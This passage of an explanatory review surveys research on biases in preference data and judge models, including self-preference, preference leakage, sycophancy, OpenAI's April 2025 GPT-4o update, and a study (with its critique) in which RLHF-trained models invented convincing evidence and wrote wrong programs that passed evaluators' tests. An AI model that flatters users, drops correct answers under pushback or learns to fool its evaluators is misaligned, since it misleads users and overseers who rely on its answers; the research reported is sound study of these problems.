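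Style seems to account for part of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Structured judging also reduced the bias, by 31.5 per cent on average, when Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose a winner on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity and then take the majority.

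Training data affects self-preference too. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained Llama models to imitate answers written by people, by one language model, or by several. All three reduced self-preference, human answers the most and answers from a single model the least. The human answers were about a third as long as the models' and had a more varied vocabulary. The study used example answers rather than preference labels, but synthetic preference pairs often contain the same kind of text.

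### Preference leakage

A model used as a judge may also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the inflated scores that result when the model generating the training data is related to the judge. Developers who use one leading model for both jobs may mistake these inflated scores for real improvement.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge contests between the students. The leakage score compares the win rate that a student receives from its own teacher with the average of the rates from the two teachers involved. If i and j are two teachers and W(i, j) is the win rate that teacher j awards to teacher i's student, the leakage for student i is

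$$\frac{W(i,i)-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i},\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}.$$

The published score averages this over both students. For example, the score would be 20 per cent if each teacher awarded its own student 60 per cent of the wins, and zero if each awarded it half.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage is therefore common but not universal. Further tests with the students of GPT-4o and Gemini showed how the score depends on the relation between judge and teacher.

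| Relation between judge and teacher | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges identified answers from their own students at about the rate expected from guessing. A small classifier, however, identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82 per cent of cases. The students had therefore picked up recognisable traits from their teachers, and these seem to affect the judges' verdicts. In a later test with GPT-4o and Gemini, paraphrasing the students' answers to remove their stylistic traits cut the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on open-ended tasks such as writing.

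Leakage was also much lower when the teacher supplied only labels. Li and colleagues first trained a model on human-written answers, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between two responses to each prompt. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent when student models were trained on the teachers' own answers. The training methods also differed, but the comparison suggests that synthetic text passes on more of a model's tendencies than synthetic labels do.

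Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama-based model for the answers, a Qwen model for the labels and an OpenAI model for the final scoring. Any preferences that the three families share would still inflate the results.

Adding a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt did not help. Li and colleagues had more success with calibration, which adjusts a judge's scores using a separate set of examples. One measure of the judge's bias is the difference between how often it wrongly picked the related model and how often it wrongly picked the other one. On human-labelled comparisons, calibration reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3.

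### Structure, length, jargon and vagueness

Some biases do not depend on who wrote an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that can raise an answer's score without improving the answer: list formatting, extra length, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. In one example, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis".

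The researchers wanted to change one feature at a time. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Four preference models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of the pairs. They scored the list version higher 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. People chose lists at a similar rate and disagreed with the models on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models and people disagreed on over 50 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. Of these features, vagueness matters most for truthfulness, because a model can avoid false statements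 by saying little that is definite.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. They examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four preference models had been trained. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. The researchers describe these as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets, some of which may include labels that did not come from humans.

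Best-of-N selection could turn even this slight preference for jargon into consistent use of it, since selection depends only on which answer scores higher. But the imbalance is only a partial explanation. Jargon often appears in expert answers, which people may prefer because they contain more information. In the rewritten pairs, where the information was supposed to stay the same, people liked jargon less than the training data would suggest. The preference models had apparently learned to reward a sign of expertise even when it added no information.

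To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs in which the rejected answer contained the unwanted feature and the preferred answer did not. The preference models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, because the models had already rated lists about as highly as people did. Developers therefore need to know how much people value a feature before training against it.

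Judge models had similar faults and deviated most from human choices on length and vagueness. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four models it tested favoured longer answers, but the fourth, a Skywork model, did not. Two judges can agree with people equally often and still make different kinds of mistake, so a single accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing between them.

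Agreement and consistency among judges also do not show that they are right about what people like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that language models associated with popular answers to how users responded on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent but did not necessarily match what users engaged with, and the models may have given too much weight to explicit logical structure. Engagement does not measure truth, but the result is a reason not to treat a judge's verdict as a prediction of how people will react.

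### Values from the base model

Developers can avoid the biases of judge models by using only human labels, but the preference model still starts out as a language model, called the base model. Christian and colleagues tested whether ten leading preference models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, kept values from their base models.

They had each preference model score a list of possible answers to 54 variants of questions such as what, in one word, is the best or worst thing ever. The answers came from word lists that psychologists use to study values. Some concerned agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, such as "success" and "capability", and others concerned communion, meaning relationships with other people, such as "love" and "friends".

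For questions about the best thing ever, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing ever. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of five and zero for Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models. For positive questions, Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

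The developers of these ten models had used different training data, which could have caused the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own preference models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference pairs and settings. The gap appeared again, and they also found it in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models assigned to the words before any preference-model training. Even the versions that had only been through pretraining showed it, so the preference labels can't have created it.

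More preference data narrowed the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model came to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model did the same for words such as "families", but a gap remained. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap. The number of pairs mattered much more than their source.

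That threshold may not apply to other models. When the researchers added a preference model built on Alibaba's Qwen, it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs. A clear gap also remained between two models that other developers trained on over 630,000 pairs. Those developers' training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well.

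The experiments used one-word answers, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" does not show how a model would score two long answers about a political dispute. The models the researchers trained themselves were also small, but the effect is unlikely to disappear in larger models, because the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters.

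A preference model trained only on human labels is still partly synthetic, because its scores combine the labellers' choices with what the base model had already learned. The base model probably has more influence where the labels are few or don't cover the issue. More labels might dilute the base model's values, but HelpSteer3 has 40,476 pairs, well below the 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed. At $1.30 each, 100,000 human pairs would cost $130,000, while the same number of synthetic helpfulness pairs would cost about $1,000. The synthetic labels, however, would come from a judge that inherited values from its own pretraining.

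## Why do preference signals reward agreeing with the user?

People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, and a preference model trained on their choices can learn to score agreement higher. Training an assistant to maximize those scores can then make it more sycophantic, so it endorses more of users' false claims. Sharma and colleagues published the first detailed evidence of this in 2023.

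"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained using human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent, even though the user said they were really not sure.

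Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models on messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. When given no information about the user, the models failed to challenge claims that needed challenging in 0.2 to 48 per cent of replies, depending on the model.

### Agreement in human preference data

To find out whether human labels reward sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts the human label from these features:

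$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first answer has more of feature i, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters reward the feature when everything else is the same. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

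Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

This analysis doesn't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction for 18,060 comparisons from the same Anthropic collection. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of them and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Much of the apparent preference for agreement in this dataset is therefore a preference for agreeing with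 claims that deserved it.

The same was not true of Chatbot Arena. Its overall margin was smaller, at 8.6 points, and its margin for valid factual claims, at 14.2, was well below the 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Community Alignment, the overall margin was only 1.5 points.

If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them is usually appropriate, and "agree with the user" predicts the labels well. A preference model that learns this rule may also reward agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a preference model to test it.

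### What the Claude 2 preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues next examined the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. On their 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation to the correction lowered this rate, but it was still 45 per cent for the hardest misconceptions.

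Human raters showed a similar pattern. The five crowdworkers who judged each pair mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so they had no opinion to defend. Some probably couldn't tell which answer was true, so labels can reward sycophancy even when raters are trying to reward the truth.

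Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked.

The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the preference model, without retraining it, by placing a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-N selection with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than selection with the original. In a harder test, they told a model to agree with users, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the original preference model to select one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected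 answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal selector that always preferred a truthful answer if there was one.

### From a reward gap to more agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $a$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $w = e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by Z, the average of w over the reference model's answers. The new share of agreeing answers is therefore $\mathbb{E}[a\,w]/Z$. The old share is $\mathbb{E}[a]$, and subtracting it gives

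$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\,w]-\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\,w)}{Z}.$$

The numerator is the covariance between agreeing and having a high weight, measured on the reference model's answers. Since Z is always positive, training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if negative. The researchers prove a parallel result for best-of-N.

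The condition is easier to read in terms of odds. If a share p of the reference model's answers agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the new share p′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer has another. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0 = e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where the reward gap Δ is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and 1/β is the optimisation strength. If 30 per cent of answers agree at the start, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. With a reward gap of 0.2 and a strength of 1, the multiplier is $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, which raises agreement to about 34 per cent. At strength 10, the multiplier is $e^{2}$, or 7.39, and agreement reaches 76 per cent.

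| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Gap 0.2, starting from 30% | Gap 0.2, starting from 1% | Gap −0.2, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% | 5% |

A gap of 0.2 corresponds to only 55 per cent of raters preferring the agreeing answer, so the small effects in Anthropic's data are large enough to matter. The effect also depends on how often the model agrees with false beliefs before training, because there is little to amplify if it almost never does.

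Real scores vary within each kind of answer. When optimisation is weak, only the average gap matters, and agreement changes by roughly $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$. When it is strong, a few very high-scoring answers can determine the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 90 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10 per cent, which are unusually persuasive, score 1. Corrections then score 0.1 higher on average. At strength 1, agreement falls from 30 to 29 per cent. At strength 10, it rises to 99 per cent, because training strongly favours the persuasive answers. A developer who checked only average scores, or tested only weak optimisation, would expect sycophancy to fall.

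### How raters create the gap

Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap back to the labels. Only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing answer with a correction, provide evidence about whether agreement should score higher. The logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs, equals the average reward gap exactly if the labels fit the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them. If the labels fit only roughly, the gap is still positive as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

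Because the average uses log-odds, a few pairs in which raters firmly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they mildly favour it. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. Agreement wins most of the pairs, but the average is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score.

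The bias towards agreement does not have to favour either side of an argument. Raters might reward agreement both with users who say that red angers bulls and with users who say that bulls see no colour. Balancing a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side would not remove this bias, since the preference model can still learn that agreement is good whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An answer that agrees with the user can seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. The rater may also hold the same misconception and choose the answer that sounds right to them. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture that such labels produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent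 raters, but they have not tested this.

### How often open preference models favour agreement

To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three open preference models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and had learned from human comparisons alone.

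Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The rate was similar for all three preference models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. Corrections scored higher on average on the remaining prompts, so weak optimisation would make the model more truthful on those prompts. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose under optimisation while others fell.

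The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is approximate. The two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for either. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a preference for encouraging language. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no false belief. The preference models were also small compared with those leading developers use.

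The researchers then checked whether the gap predicts how optimisation affects sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. This result matches the theory, but the test was fairly easy because the same preference model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The researchers also found that the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

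### Sycophancy before preference training

The formula describes how training changes the share of agreeing answers, but not where the initial share comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to final release. It used multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly, and found two behaviours with different origins.

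After pretraining alone, every model tested deferred to claims in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. It also made the models surer of their own answers, so they changed them less often even when a claim influenced them just as much.

The second behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user objected. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every later version abandoned them more often than the pretrained model it came from. The increase began when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preference pairs. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

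Yao and colleagues' main experiments tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason at length may behave differently. Still, they give a good reason not to attribute all sycophancy to preference labels. Better labels would not necessarily remove sycophancy that a model had learned from web pages or example answers.

### A penalty for agreement

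Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops preference training from making sycophancy worse. It subtracts an amount λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. This multiplies the weight of those answers by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, so the new odds of agreement become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}.$$

Agreement stays at its original level if the last two factors cancel, which requires

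$$\lambda = \beta\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If corrections already have the higher average weight, no penalty is needed, so λ is zero. When all answers of the same kind have the same score, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ and the formula reduces to λ = Δ. A reward gap of 0.2 then requires a penalty of 0.2 at any optimisation strength. When scores vary within a kind, the required penalty depends on the strength. In the example with a few very persuasive answers, it is zero at strength 1 and about 0.57 at strength 10.

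The penalty leaves the rest of the preference signal unchanged, so training still favors better-written answers, both among those that agree with the user and among those that correct the user. The researchers prove that, among policies that do not increase agreement, the one trained with the penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

It is also a modest goal, because if 30 per cent of answers endorsed a false belief before training, 30 per cent still do afterwards. A developer who wants less sycophancy has to set a larger penalty. With a gap of 0.2 and a strength of 10, a penalty of 0.5 would reduce agreement from 30 to about 2 per cent.

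Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest using one value for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then gave less sycophantic answers.

Either version needs a detector to decide which answers to penalise during training, based on whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. If the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one, it penalises the model for agreeing with a user who is right. Endorsement can also be hard to detect, because an answer can support a false belief by leaving out objections or hedging in the user's favour.

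Optimisation makes the detector's mistakes more serious. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in five and makes no other errors. With a starting share of 30 per cent, a gap of 0.2, a penalty of 0.2 and a strength of 10, agreement rises to 49 per cent, whereas a perfect detector would have kept it at 30. About two thirds of the agreeing answers are now ones the detector misses, up from one fifth, so training has taught the model to agree in ways that are harder to notice.

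Current detectors are useful but far from perfect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether responses suggested that the user had done something wrong, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 per cent of 300 responses. The annotators agreed with each other only 75.2 per cent of the time, so some cases were unclear to people too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

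Different models can also reach different verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judge models assessed the same 300 conversations. All four agreed on 70 per cent, and at least three agreed on 91 per cent. All these tests used ordinary answers, and a detector would probably do worse on answers from a model trained against it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

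The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version.

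The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

The finished model also generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong.

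The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI says such tests rely on measures like thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a test that counted them could not show whether users gave them for the wrong reasons.

OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, what its tests showed, and when it withdrew the update, but it is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It calls its view that each change may have contributed an early assessment. Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter, earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports an experiment in which the company retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The shorter account attributes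 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the same explanation but adds no evidence for it.

The explanation is plausible because slightly changing the weights of several training signals can reverse which answer a model usually gives, as in the earlier example of a preference model combined with a fact-checking signal. Neither account gives the weights OpenAI used.

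Memory may have contributed to sycophancy without affecting training. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues later placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The users were invented, so these numbers do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

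### Do synthetic labels avoid the problem?

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, which might avoid annotators' biases. But their mathematics applies to labels from any source. If a judge model tends to choose the agreeing answer when only one of two answers agrees with the user, it creates a reward gap just as a person would. Using judge models would therefore reduce the gap only if they have less of this tendency than people do.

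Judge models seem to prefer flattering language more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and had GPT-4o write a flattering and a neutral version of an answer to each. People chose the flattering version about half the time. Three judge models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

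The four trained preference models in the same study chose flattery about as often as people did, or slightly less often. But they often chose it on different pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on about 40 per cent of all pairs. Extra training against flattery raised the disagreement to 44 per cent, because the models had not been overrating flattery.

This experiment measured the judges' preference for phrases like "your insightful question", not for false claims. A judge might prefer flattering answers and still reject answer A in the bull example because it is wrong. The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

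Other evidence suggests that models are less sycophantic as judges than in conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then showed each model a conflicting answer from another model. In one condition, this answer came as a reply from the user. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. Models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came from the user. Casual objections also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the objections included little or no reasoning.

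*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar difference on personal disputes. Models that judged a user's conduct wrong in an independent evaluation often softened or withheld that judgement when replying to the user.

A judge that labels preference pairs isn't talking to the user, but it reads the user's message, including any false belief, and must decide which answer serves that user better. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition, neither answer belonged to a user, so their result may not carry over fully to this judge.

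The judge's instructions also affect whether it rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that sound desirable but might lead a judge to reward agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also prepared an opposite set of criteria for each value and trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B on the grades from each set.

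After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites and 37.9 per cent for a model trained with neutral criteria. The difference grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points at step 10. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The effects are modest, especially given that the researchers chose these values expecting a problem. Twenty values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. Even so, a developer who asks a judge to reward kindness may also be rewarding agreement.

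Judges can recognise sycophancy when a developer asks them to look for it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), four models clearly distinguished answers written to be sycophantic from neutral or moderately supportive ones. Deliberately exaggerated examples are easier to spot than ordinary ones, but the result suggests that a judge's preference for flattery depends partly on its prompt. Sharma and colleagues similarly improved a trained preference model by requesting truthful answers.

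None of these experiments gave the same pairs to human raters and judge models, trained a policy on each set of labels, and compared how often the two policies endorsed false beliefs. Until someone does, developers who switch to synthetic labels can't assume that sycophancy will fall. The most promising approach is to have the judge assess the user's claim before it compares the answers. This works only if the judge can recall or look up whether the claim is true.

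## Do models learn to sound right instead of being right?

Raters may approve a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative or takes too long to check, even if it doesn't agree with the user. Preference training rewards what raters approve, so it could teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing. There is good evidence that people miss errors in confident answers, and that training can make models more confident. The evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people is weaker, because the main experiment had serious flaws.

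### How tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

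That could mean people cared little about factual errors or didn't find them. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either assertively, like an expert, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

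| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

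The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so it is uncertain whether the assertive answers contained more errors. They had also designed the experiment, so they were not neutral judges. Even so, neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 2.2 versus 24.6 per cent.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, so a preference model could easily learn to reward an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this in finished models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

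### Training a model to persuade evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

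In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a preference model. People in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

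| Measure | Reading, task-specific labels | Reading, Chatbot Arena labels | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific labels, evaluators judging the trained model were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

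The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The answers had changed, however. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests.

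Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The researchers called the behaviour unintended because they had not instructed the models to mislead anyone and believed they had used standard training methods. As a check, they also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

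### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but found problems in its code. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper.

In the reading task, the preference model was given the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument that sounded right but could not check it against the story.

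The policy didn't see the full stories either, because the training code cut each one to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The critics showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy therefore usually had to guess. When the critics repeated the original training, the resulting policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

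The critics then reran the version that used Chatbot Arena labels, giving the full story to both the policy and the preference model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and got the policy to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 per cent in the original experiment.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompting but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. When they had repeated the original training, accuracy fell as the preference score rose, but this time it did not. They attribute the earlier fall entirely to the missing story. However, the fall disappeared while the story was still missing, which suggests that the older model or prompting contributed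 too.

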